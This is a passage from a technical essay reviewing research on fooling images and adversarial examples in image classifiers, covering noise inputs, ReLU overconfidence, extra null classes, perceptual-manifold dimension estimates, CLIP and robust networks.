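Nguyen and colleagues suspected that indirectly encoded images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits. To find out what the retrained network had learned to assign to the extra "fooling" class, they ran it on 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures. It put 45 of them in that class. The network had therefore at least partly learned to detect the style of one image generator, rather than to detect that an image shows nothing. Roos's null models raise the same concern, since they may have learned to detect speckle.

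The later experiments support this concern. Gupta and colleagues added a 1,001st class with 10,000 fooling images made by the attack under test. For static made with the direct encoding, ResNet-50's median confidence fell from 79.51% to 2.60%, but AlexNet's and ViT-B/16's stayed above 99%. With up to three times as many trials, the search from a black image still reached at least 97% on all three networks. This was a rather unfavourable test of an extra class, though, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained whole networks. The new class therefore had to rely on features that the network had learned for recognising objects.

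### Random noise

These images were all found by a search, but Goodfellow and colleagues tested how often noise fools a classifier without one. They made 10,000 noise images the size of MNIST digits by drawing each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever the classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A maxout network made an error on 98.35% of the images, and its average confidence in those errors was 92.8%.

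A classifier does not need to be deep to make these errors. Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers and computes each logit as a single weighted sum of the pixels, made errors on 59.8% of the same images. Radial basis function networks made none, so not every classifier that must choose a digit behaves this way.

The errors were spread very unevenly across the classes. The maxout network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the false positives were labelled as frogs, and none as aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. This fits poorly with the idea that every class spreads widely through the empty space, because a few classes took up most of it in these samples.

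But the share of a region that a class occupies seems to be a poor guide to how far away the class's boundary is. Goodfellow and colleagues took single gradient steps from noise inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier towards a chosen class. The step succeeded every time for trucks, although none of the original false positives had been a truck. It succeeded 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, the hardest class, and 75.3% of the time on average. They don't give the size of the step, so it can't be compared with the usual perturbation budgets.

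"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also describes a maxout network trained to make no errors on Gaussian noise, without reducing its accuracy on digits. One step of the fast gradient sign method from a noise image still fooled the network, so training it to reject noise samples had not made it reject the points around them.

This noise has a further problem as evidence about images. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, but a value drawn from a standard normal distribution has only a 34% chance of falling in that range. The chance that all 784 pixels do so is about one in 10³⁶⁶, so all 10,000 MNIST samples almost certainly lay outside the cube of possible images.

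### Why confidence grows far from the data

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these confident labels to the near-linear behaviour of their networks, because a linear model makes more extreme predictions the farther an input is from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) formalised this observation as a theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

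A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common type of unit in modern networks according to Huchette and colleagues, takes a weighted sum u of its inputs and outputs max(0, u). It is active when it passes the sum on unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. While the same units stay active, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into finitely many flat-sided pieces, called linear regions, and within each region every logit follows a single formula of this kind. Linear regions are different from decision regions, since a single decision region can contain many linear regions.

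The theorem concerns what happens when an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α. For almost every x, there is a class k such that

p_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

The theorem assumes that no two classes have logits with identical weights in any linear region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this assumption unless its output is constant.

The proof has three steps:

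1. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line. Linear regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't re-enter it. There are finitely many of them, so the line must eventually stay in one for good.
2. In this last region, each logit is a straight-line function of α, with the form z_k = s_k α + a_k. For almost every x, one class has a steeper slope s_k than all the others.
3. The gap between that class's logit and every other logit then grows without limit. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of the class approaches 1.

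In a classifier with a single input x and two classes whose logits are 2x and 0, the first class has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). This is 88% at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 5. If all the training examples of the first class are near x = 1, the classifier is more confident at x = 5, which is unlike anything it was trained on, than at any of those examples. At x = −5, it gives the second class a probability of 99.995%.

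A common correction for overconfidence is to divide all logits by a constant, called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the confidence still reaches 99.995%, but at x = 50 instead of x = 5. More elaborate measures don't avoid the problem either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several measures of uncertainty, including ones computed from multiple ReLU networks, also settle at fixed values far from the data.

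According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the result is about ReLU networks, and people often overstate its scope. It does not apply to networks with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, because their logits stay bounded (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, 2024).

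### An extra class that wins far away

An ordinary null class does not reliably solve this problem, since its logit is piecewise linear too. Far from the data, the null logit is the highest only in directions where it has the largest slope. Suppose the null logit in the example is 3x − 4. At x = 5 it is 11 and the next highest logit is 10, so the null class gets 73% of the probability. At x = −5 it is −19, and the null class gets almost none. A ReLU network could represent 3|x| − 4 instead, which would be the highest logit on both sides, but training does not guarantee that the network will learn this function.

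Rashid and colleagues solve this by squaring. Let G(x) be the list of outputs from the network's last hidden layer. They give the extra class the logit

z_null = w · G(x)² + b

where the square applies to each output separately and all the weights in w are positive. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to G(x), so a term that grows with its square must eventually overtake them. They prove that, under a condition similar to the one in Hein's theorem, the extra class wins in almost every direction if one goes far enough from the data in a ReLU network.

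In the example, G(x) could be x, with a null logit of x² − 4. At x = 1, the two ordinary classes have logits of 2 and 0 and the null class has −3, which gives the null class a probability of 0.6%. At x = 5, the ordinary logits are 10 and 0 and the null logit is 21, so the null class's probability rises to 99.998%. The null class also has the highest probability at x = −5.

Rashid and colleagues tested this on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on noise shifted 10,000 units in a random direction. They measured how much of the noise a network accepted when its threshold let through 95% of real test images. With the squared logit, the network accepted 0% on all five image collections. With an ordinary null class trained on the same outside images, the results were erratic. On MNIST, that network accepted none of the multiplied noise but 99.9% of the shifted noise.

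On inputs with normal pixel values, the advantage mostly vanished. The CIFAR-10 network with the squared logit accepted an average of 6.0% of images across six collections of photographs and noise that did not belong to the training classes, compared with 5.7% for the network with an ordinary null class. The proof establishes how the extra class behaves at distances that no image can reach, but apparently makes little difference at smaller distances.

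### Back inside the cube

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is limited because pixel values are bounded, so one can't multiply an image by an ever-larger factor and still have an image. If x in the example could only run from 0 to 1, the confidence would never exceed 88%. One therefore has to test by experiment whether a real network reaches high confidence within these bounds.

They scaled up uniform noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10, which puts most of these inputs outside the cube. In a second version, they brought the noise back into the cube by setting every value above 1 to 1. On each of four image datasets, the networks still classified at least 98.7% of these inputs with more than 95% confidence.

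However, these results come from an unusual part of the cube, because multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and cutting it off at 1 sets about 88% of the values to full brightness. The result is a mostly white image with some darker or coloured specks. On blurred noise that filled the normal range of brightness, an ordinary network's average confidence was 82.5% for CIFAR-10 and 46.3% for MNIST. The MNIST figure is half what Goodfellow and his co-authors found with a maxout network. The comparison is loose because the networks and the noise were different, but impossible pixel values may explain some of the gap.

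But when Hein and colleagues used projected gradient descent to change each pixel of the blurred noise by up to 0.3, the average confidence rose to 100% on all four collections.

The near-black images from Gupta and his co-authors support the same conclusion, and they also show that the theorem is not needed to explain such images. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation, which bounds its logits, so scaling up an input can't push its confidence arbitrarily close to 1. Bounded logits can still be large enough to give 99.99% confidence, however, and ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three networks to fool with near-black images.

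### Confident labels and nearby boundaries

Step 4 requires the regions of wrong classes to come close to real images, and high confidence far from real images is not evidence that they do. In the one-dimensional example, where the boundary is at x = 0, the point x = 5 gets a more confident label than x = 1 because it is farther from the boundary. For the same reason, it takes a larger change to alter its label. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* shows that the output probabilities of ReLU networks become less and less sensitive to small input changes as the input moves away from the data. An adversarial example instead depends on a small input change causing a large change in the output.

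In the diagram that Nguyen and colleagues use to interpret their results, adversarial examples lie just across a boundary from a real image, while fooling images lie far from the training data. They had thought that evolution might produce almost the same image for every class, since tiny changes are enough to switch a label, but the images turned out very diverse. This diversity doesn't prove that the boundaries were far away, because random mutations are a poor way to find the precise directions that adversarial examples need.

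The near-black images change at most 1.25% of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet input, each by at most 1, so they are no more than about 43 units from black. An attack with a budget of 4/255 can move an image at most 6.1 units, and two random points in the cube are typically about 158 units apart. Confident examples of nearly all the classes are therefore fairly close together around the black image, but they may still be several times farther from it than a standard attack could reach. These distances are also measured from a black image rather than a photograph.

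Training can also move a network's decision boundaries away from real images without stopping it from giving confident labels to images that belong to none of its classes. Adversarially trained networks resist small changes to real images, but *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) notes that, like ordinary networks, they are still overconfident on images from outside the training classes.

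Hein and colleagues tried the reverse, training networks to have low confidence on noise and then measuring their confidence on adversarial images. The networks had no null class and were trained to split their confidence on noise evenly among the ordinary classes. This is close to the control missing from Roos's study, although the outside images were different. For the ten-class collections, the training reduced average confidence on noise to 10%, the lowest possible value, so a network does not need an extra output to signal that an image belongs to none of its classes.

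Training on noise alone gave almost no protection against attacks, and average confidence on adversarial CIFAR-10 images stayed at 100%. A stronger version searched near each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and trained the network to give low confidence there too. Average confidence on adversarial images then fell to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 36.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but only to 85.4% on MNIST.

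These networks had never trained on an adversarial example, so the drop in confidence supports a link between the labels of empty regions and adversarial vulnerability. The support is only partial because the experiment measured the networks' confidence, not whether they recovered the right label. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images would also have accepted 59% of the adversarial ones.

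## How much of image space a network assigns to each class

The fooling images show that the empty parts of the cube contain confidently classified examples of nearly every class, but scattered examples reveal little about how far each class extends. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues published the most direct attempt to measure that extent. They estimated the dimension of each class's perceptual manifold, the set of images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9, and argue that adversarial examples exist because this dimension is so high.

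### Collecting confident images

The perceptual manifolds of different classes cannot overlap, because two probabilities above 0.9 would add up to more than one. Each manifold contains too many images to list, so Salvatore and colleagues collected samples. Each sample starts as uniform noise. The program moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises the logarithm of the class's probability, clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit, and repeats both steps until the probability passes 0.9. A sample therefore usually lies just inside the edge of the manifold, at a point the search could reach from its starting noise. They collected up to a million samples per class. Robust networks sometimes needed a modified search, and the search failed for two combinations of network and class.

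### Two ways to estimate a dimension

The participation ratio starts from the covariance matrix of the samples, which records how the pixel values vary together. For images with D pixel values, its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D are the amounts of variance along D perpendicular directions, and

d_PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The ratio roughly counts the directions that account for most of the variance. It is 100 if 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, but 1.2 if one of those 100 directions has 90% of the variance and the other 99 share the remainder.

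The two-nearest-neighbours method looks at distances instead. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. If the samples come from a set of dimension d, this quotient μ has the distribution

F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

so its median is 2^(1/d). That is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. One can therefore work backwards from the observed quotients to d.

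*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio comes out too low when there are few samples. The neighbour method needs exponentially more samples as d grows, and Salvatore and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds because they were still rising at a million samples. But the method gave far too high a figure when Chun and colleagues added noise to artificial data of known dimension.

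### Thousands of dimensions against ten

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,000 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For real photographs in a class, these measures gave about 10 and 20, respectively. On ImageNet, where Salvatore and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The researchers call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

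They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and the same trend appeared on ImageNet. But even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of photographs.

Most of the samples look like noise. The exceptions all came from the lowest-dimensional classes of robust networks. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 60.04% robust accuracy produced a recognisable dog and horse, from classes with participation ratios of around 300.

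### The noise at the start

There is a problem with the largest of these numbers. In uniform noise every pixel varies independently with a variance of 1/12, so all D eigenvalues are equal and the participation ratio is D. With a finite number of samples N, chance makes the measured eigenvalues slightly unequal, and the ratio comes to about

D / (1 + D/N)

For a million noise images, that is 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size. These are roughly the figures reported for the standard networks, and one could get them without running a network.

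The reason is that the search starts from noise and may hardly have to move. If each sample is its starting image plus a tiny change, the samples vary almost exactly the way the noise did. Three results suggest this happened. The eigenvalues for ordinary networks form a narrow peak near 0.1, close to the 1/12 (about 0.083) expected from the noise alone. The samples have the flat power spectrum of white noise, with no more strength in coarse patterns than in fine ones. And for the networks with the highest dimensions, the squared distance between the start and end of the search falls towards zero.

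Images of a single solid colour vary in only three ways (the amounts of red, green and blue). If the search had started from such images and barely moved them, the participation ratio would be about 3. With photographs as the starting images, the ratio would be closer to 10 for the same network and class. For ordinary networks, then, the participation ratio mostly describes the starting images.

But the experiment did show that a small step from each of a million random noise images was enough to reach any of the ten classes, so each class must come close to nearly all such images. This is the best evidence so far for the strong reading of step 3, that many classes extend through the empty space and come close to other images. The evidence comes from the short distances, and the dimension adds little to it.

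Salvatore and colleagues also checked whether distances from noise predict distances from real images by repeating the search from photographs of other classes, with "truck" as the target. Across the networks, the two distances were strongly correlated, and the distance from photographs was consistently a little shorter. This extends the finding to step 4, because confident "truck" images are about as close to real photographs as they are to noise. It doesn't explain why they are close. Searching for the nearest confident "truck" from a photograph of a dog is very nearly an adversarial attack, so the check mostly restates the vulnerability that the theory is supposed to explain. The comparison also covers only distances, so it doesn't show what dimension the photographs would have given.

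### Slices through photographs

An older measurement avoids the noise problem. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, used the fact that two flat sets in a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, a line and a plane usually meet (1 + 2 = 3), while two lines usually miss. They laid a random flat slice of dimension d through a training photograph and searched the slice for an image that the network assigned to another class. If slices need d* dimensions before the search reliably reaches a probability of 50% for that class, the class region has an effective dimension of about D − d*.

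For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, the measure was above 3,000 for every class. A search that could change the image along only about 70 of the 3,072 directions, chosen at random, could still usually reach any class. Starting from other kinds of image made no difference, so the wide reach of the classes is not an artefact of starting from noise.

This effective dimension depends on how wide a region looks from the starting photograph. A small region nearby can look as wide as a large one far away, just as a coin at arm's length can cover the moon. The method also sets no limit on how far the search may travel. A high effective dimension therefore means that an attacker can find the class in most slices, though it may be far from the photograph.

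Fort and colleagues also found that better networks tended to have higher-dimensional classes, which is a bigger problem for the later theory. They compared networks of 11 widths, each trained from 15 random starting points. Adding random noise to the images caused fewer extra errors in the networks with higher-dimensional classes. Networks with higher-dimensional classes were also more accurate on 15 kinds of corrupted photographs. Dimension rose with the size of the training set and fell when they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. Averaging several networks was the only improvement that lowered the dimension.

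Both results can be true, because random noise and corruptions are milder tests than attacks, and none of these networks had adversarial training. Still, a high dimension can't be a defect in itself if it also occurs with large training sets and good accuracy.

The two studies also differ on photographs. Fort and colleagues give the CIFAR-10 classes an average participation ratio of 260, while Salvatore gives about 10. The difference matters a lot because, if the ratio were 260, the most robust networks would already match the photographs. But Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 directions hold 90% of the variance. That is hard to reconcile with 260, since it limits the participation ratio to at most 98 / 0.9², or 121, however the remaining variance is distributed. Salvatore's figure is more plausible.

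### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model in which the perceptual manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in the D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

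The 1/6 is the sum of two variances of 1/12 in each direction, one from the random point and one from the random centre. The ellipsoid is flat in D − d directions, so each of these directions adds the full 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid extends R of that distance towards the point.

They drew the semi-axes at random between 6 and 30 so that the volume of the full-dimensional ellipsoid would roughly match their estimate for the ordinary network. This makes R about 19.3. For d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, and the second is zero because √(20/6) is about 1.8, which is less than R. For d = 3,060, the first term is 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, for a total of 13.

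In the simulations, the squared distance was about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids, which agrees with the formula, and about 50 for full-dimensional ones, which is about four times what the formula predicts. The formula is wrong in the second case because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius R and so ignores the many short axes. Solving for the nearest point on an ellipsoid with the actual range of axes gives a little over 50, as in the simulation.

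So the distance does collapse in this model, but it is still larger than a typical attack can cover. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, and an attack with the usual budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.7.

In the model, dimension also matters only in combination with size. A ball with a radius of 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but its squared distance from a random point is about 468, only slightly less than the 512 between two random points. The participation ratio is the same for this ball as for one that fills the space, because shrinking all the samples towards their average doesn't change it.

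Dimension also doesn't determine volume. A 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of 0.99 has the same dimension as one with sides of 1, but only 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume. The perceptual manifolds of ten classes don't overlap, so on average each fills a tenth of the cube or less. If all ten are close to nearly every noise image, they must be interleaved, like the colours in a finely woven cloth.

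Comparing networks with people is difficult for a similar reason. The figure of about 10 describes a collection of photographs, whereas the human counterpart of a perceptual manifold is every image that a person would confidently call a cat. That set includes cats with faint speckle in any pattern, so strictly speaking it is full-dimensional too. Speckle affects the participation ratio less. If people could still recognise the photographs after someone added pixel noise with as much total variance as the photographs themselves, the ratio would rise from 10 to about 40. This is well short of 3,000, but it suggests that the reported gap depends partly on which images are counted.

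### Counting the regions around an image

Fort (2023) also studied the interleaving in *Multi-attacks*, by looking for a single perturbation that, when added to many images, would change each one to its own randomly chosen class. On a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, this worked on every image in batches of up to about 160.

Fort used this to estimate how many confident regions surround an image. If a perturbation moves each of n images into a region of a random class, the chance that all of them reach their intended classes is (1/C)ⁿ, where C is the number of classes. For some perturbation to succeed, there must be about Cⁿ regions to choose from. With C = 1,000 and n in the hundreds, he puts the number at 10^O(100), a one followed by on the order of a hundred zeros.

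The estimate treats the perturbation as a random draw, an assumption that can fail badly. For example, if n images each lie beside one flat boundary between two classes, the boundaries face in independent directions, and there are at least n pixel values to adjust, then a single perturbation can put every image on whichever side the attacker chooses. The formula would then give 2ⁿ regions around each image, although there are only two. The experiment therefore shows how much freedom an attacker has in a space with 150,528 dimensions, but is weaker evidence about the number of regions.

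Multi-attacks on random noise with the same average brightness and contrast as real images succeeded about as often as attacks on the real images, and needed perturbations of a similar size. As with the truck photographs, the region around a real image seems no harder to attack than the region around noise. However, the perturbations were large by the usual standards, so this is little evidence about inputs very close to the starting image.

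### Whether lower dimension causes robustness

The main evidence for the theory is only a correlation across the 18 networks. Nobody lowered the dimension of a network's perceptual manifolds and then checked whether its robustness improved. The networks differ in architecture and training data, and the robust ones are robust mostly because of adversarial training, which could reduce vulnerability and dimension separately.

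The sampling method may also produce some of the correlation. A robust network's output changes slowly as the pixels change, so the search has to move further from the noise before the probability reaches 0.9. The further it moves, the more of the noise it replaces with patterns that the samples share, which lowers the participation ratio. For the lowest-dimensional manifolds, the squared distance travelled was about 600, compared with 512 between two random points. If this explanation is right, the measured dimension is partly another measure of robustness, and we would expect the two to be correlated. The same applies to Salvatore and colleagues' second prediction, that distance increases as dimension falls.

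The fixed threshold of 90% confidence adds to the effect, because robust networks are usually less confident than ordinary ones, so 90% is a more extreme value for them. A fairer comparison might set each network's threshold at its own typical confidence on real photographs.

Some individual results don't fit a simple rule either. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios ranging from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so its frog class was about as high-dimensional as the classes of a network with no robustness.

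The distances also cast doubt on whether perceptual manifolds are the right sets to measure. For the most robust networks, a confident image of a chosen class is about 24 units from a noise image, and probably over 20 from a photograph. These are upper bounds, since the search may not take the shortest route. Yet attackers can fool the network whose robust accuracy is 71.07% on more than a quarter of test images by moving each image no more than 1.7 units. An attacker only has to cross the nearest decision boundary, not reach a region where the network is 90% confident in a particular class.

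A better test of the theory would be to train a network to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, without showing it any adversarial examples, and then attack it. If the network resisted the attacks, that would support the theory much more strongly than the correlation does.

### A network with no forced choice

The result most relevant to forced classification comes from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP converts each image or text into a vector, a list of 512 numbers. It scores an image and a text by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

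Salvatore and colleagues defined CLIP's perceptual manifold for a text as all the images with a similarity to it of at least 0.6. A photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a simple description of it, such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25, so the threshold excludes ordinary photographs of cats as well as unmodified noise.

The search from noise could still reach 0.6. With 32-by-32 inputs, the participation ratio was about 2,650 for both "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck". This is clearly below the 3,063 for untouched noise, so these samples had moved a fair amount. At full resolution, the ratio was over 135,000 for several descriptions of scenes such as bedrooms, and just as high for the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". All the samples looked like noise.

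How these images look depends a good deal on the search method. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) also adjusted images to raise their CLIP similarity to a text, but they built each image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 and adjusted all the layers together. They also shifted the image at random and added noise during the search. This produced recognisable volcanoes and winter streets, although CLIP was not trained to generate images. Adjusting the pixels directly produced the familiar noise-like patterns. So the images that CLIP matches closely to a text include both sensible pictures and noise, and a sampler that starts from noise and stops at the first success will mostly find noise.

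CLIP scores an image against each text separately here, so an image can pass the threshold for many texts or for none, and the texts don't partition the input space. For every text that Salvatore and colleagues tried, some noise-like images still pass. CLIP rejects plain static at this threshold, for example, but someone can adjust the static until CLIP accepts it as a bedroom. A concept can evidently spread through the empty space without a forced choice among classes, even when the model is able to reject images.

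A simpler cause may be that these networks reduce many numbers to a few. Fixing all 512 of CLIP's outputs imposes 512 conditions on 150,528 pixel values. If any image meets those conditions, there is generally a family of such images with about 150,016 dimensions. Fixing all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier likewise leaves about 3,062 dimensions free. This is true with or without a softmax, and for robust networks as well as fragile ones. It therefore explains why huge families of images share the same output, but not why those images are close to photographs.

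CLIP does not entirely rule out softmax as a cause, because CLIP is trained with a softmax. For each image, the loss compares the image's similarity to its correct caption with its similarity to the other captions in the batch, and it falls as the correct caption becomes more similar relative to the others. This comparison does not train CLIP to give a low score to an image that matches no caption, because every training image comes with a matching one.

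## Whether dividing up the whole space puts boundaries close to images

According to step 4, real images lie close to the regions of wrong classes because those regions fill the empty space. A toy problem shows why this causal claim is doubtful. Its images are the size of CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values each. Class A contains a single dark grey image with every value at 0.25, and class B contains a light grey one with every value at 0.75.

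The obvious classifier assigns each image to the class whose grey is nearer. This brightness rule checks whether the average of the image's 3,072 values is below or above 0.5, and it labels every point in the cube. To push the dark grey over the boundary, an attacker has to raise the average by 0.25. The smallest per-pixel change that does this is to raise every value by 0.25, or about 64/255, which is eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

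Another rule uses a fine chequerboard laid over the image. It multiplies each value on a white square by 1.01 and each value on a black square by −0.99, adds up the results, and outputs "B" if the total is above 15.36. A uniform grey of brightness g gets a total of 1,536 × (1.01 − 0.99) × g = 30.72g, which is 7.68 for the dark grey and 23.04 for the light grey. The rule classifies both images correctly, and it also labels the whole cube. But an attacker can raise the white squares by ε and lower the black ones by ε, which adds 1,536 × (1.01 + 0.99) × ε = 3,072ε to the total. The dark grey is 7.68 below the threshold, so it can be pushed to the boundary with ε = 0.0025, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

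Both boundaries pass through the centre of the cube and cut it into equal halves. The two rules label the data identically, cover the same amount of the space and give each class the same share of it, but an input must change a hundred times as much to cross one boundary as to cross the other.

The brightness rule also shows that step 3 can hold without step 4. The average of 3,072 random values is typically within about 0.005 of 0.5, so changing each value by about that much is enough to switch the label of most static images. Both classes therefore come close to practically every static image, as the strong reading of step 3 requires, while the two greys stay 0.25 from the boundary. Salvatore and colleagues found that their trained networks' classes were about as close to photographs as to noise, but a full partition doesn't guarantee this.

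### How far apart real classes are

The two greys are very different images. If some photographs of cats and dogs had nearly identical pixel values, every classifier would have a boundary close to them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked for this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by finding the closest pair of images from different classes in each of four collections. They measured distance by the largest difference at any single pixel value, as the usual budget does. Two images from different classes need to be more than twice the budget apart. Otherwise an attacker could turn both into the same picture, and at least one would get a wrong label.

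| Collection | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance | Budget in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

These distances are between training images; those from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. Its budget of 0.005 is about a third of the customary 4/255, but half the distance between classes also exceeds 4/255. Yang and colleagues had to exclude a handful of images, including duplicates with conflicting labels. In SVHN, they excluded three of 73,257.

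They then proved that any data separated in this way have a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Let 2r be the smallest distance between images of different classes. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest possible image from any class. A cat image is at least 2r from every dog image. If an attacker changes it by less than r, it is still less than r from a cat image and more than r from every dog image, so it keeps its label.

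This is the brightness rule with many images per class instead of one. It has no null class, so it labels everything in the cube, including static and photographs of buses. For well-separated data, a classifier can therefore divide up the whole space and still be perfectly robust up to half the distance between the classes.

The proof assumes a complete list of the possible images of each class, but the measurements cover only collected images, and a larger collection could contain closer pairs. A distance of 0.212 also guarantees only that two images differ by that much in one of their 3,072 values, which may be hard for a network to use. Yang and colleagues did construct networks that were accurate and robust on some of these collections, but they did so to show that such networks exist and did not offer the construction as a training method.

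Yang's theorem rules out the claim that a full partition *must* put boundaries close to images, but it leaves open whether ordinary training will put them there. The existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee that an algorithm can learn one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learning algorithm always finds a perfectly accurate one. Even this does not guarantee that an algorithm could learn a classifier that is both accurate and robust from the data.

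### Robust networks that still have to choose

Adversarial training moves the boundaries away from the images, at least partly. The network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Bunzel gives a higher figure of 75.28%, but for a modified version of the same network, which RobustBench ranks second because a stronger attack reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

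The ordinary network at the bottom of the ranking has 0% robust accuracy and belongs to the same WideResNet family as the leader. Both have to assign every input to one of ten classes, so forced classification can't explain the difference of nearly 74 points between them.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the leading network is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra images from image generators. Yang and colleagues held the architecture and the data fixed. Under a ten-step projected gradient descent attack, their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 0.00% accuracy. A network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises abrupt changes in the output, had 48.58%. However, its accuracy on unaltered images was 84.46%, compared with 93.81% for the ordinary network.

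They also measured how fast each network's outputs can change near a test image, as the largest ratio of output change to pixel change within the budget. The average was 425.71 for the ordinary network and 13.05 for the TRADES network. This is only indirect evidence about boundaries, since multiplying all the logits by ten would raise the ratio without moving any boundary. But the difference fits the robustness results, and it shows that the ratio varies greatly among classifiers that label every input.

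Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however large the network and dataset. In a small study with human viewers, they also estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, including a horse that no longer looked like one. If these estimates are right, better classifiers could gain about 16 more points on this benchmark. Forced choice may or may not explain that gap. It may also have contributed to the vulnerability that adversarial training removes, since adversarial training could work without addressing the cause.

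Yang and colleagues measured a distance of at least 54/255 between training photographs of different CIFAR-10 classes, but the human results show that some photographs stop looking like their class after a change of 8/255. The distance to the nearest photograph of another class therefore overestimates the distance to the nearest image that a person would label differently.

### Many small changes that add up

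If the partition doesn't bring boundaries close, something else has to. Goodfellow and colleagues start with a single weighted sum, w · x, where x is the image and w the list of weights. A perturbation η changes the sum by w · η. Under a per-pixel budget of ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. If there are n pixel values and the weights have an average size of m, the sum grows by

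ε × m × n

If a linear classifier's weights have an average size of 0.01 and each pixel value can change by up to 8/255, its score can change by about 1 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 47 for an ImageNet input. The limit per pixel value is the same in both cases, but the ImageNet input has 49 times as many pixel values.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each pixel value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the sum for a CIFAR-10 image typically changes by about 0.02 instead of 1. Training with random noise therefore gave little protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with maxout networks on MNIST. The fast gradient sign method fooled these networks on 86.2% or 90.4% of the images, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Adversarial training lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

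Two further results favour the linear account. The attack at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of logistic regression, a linear classifier, from 1.6% to 99% on telling 3s from 7s. A single step along the gradient also fools deep networks, which would be surprising if their outputs curved sharply within that distance.

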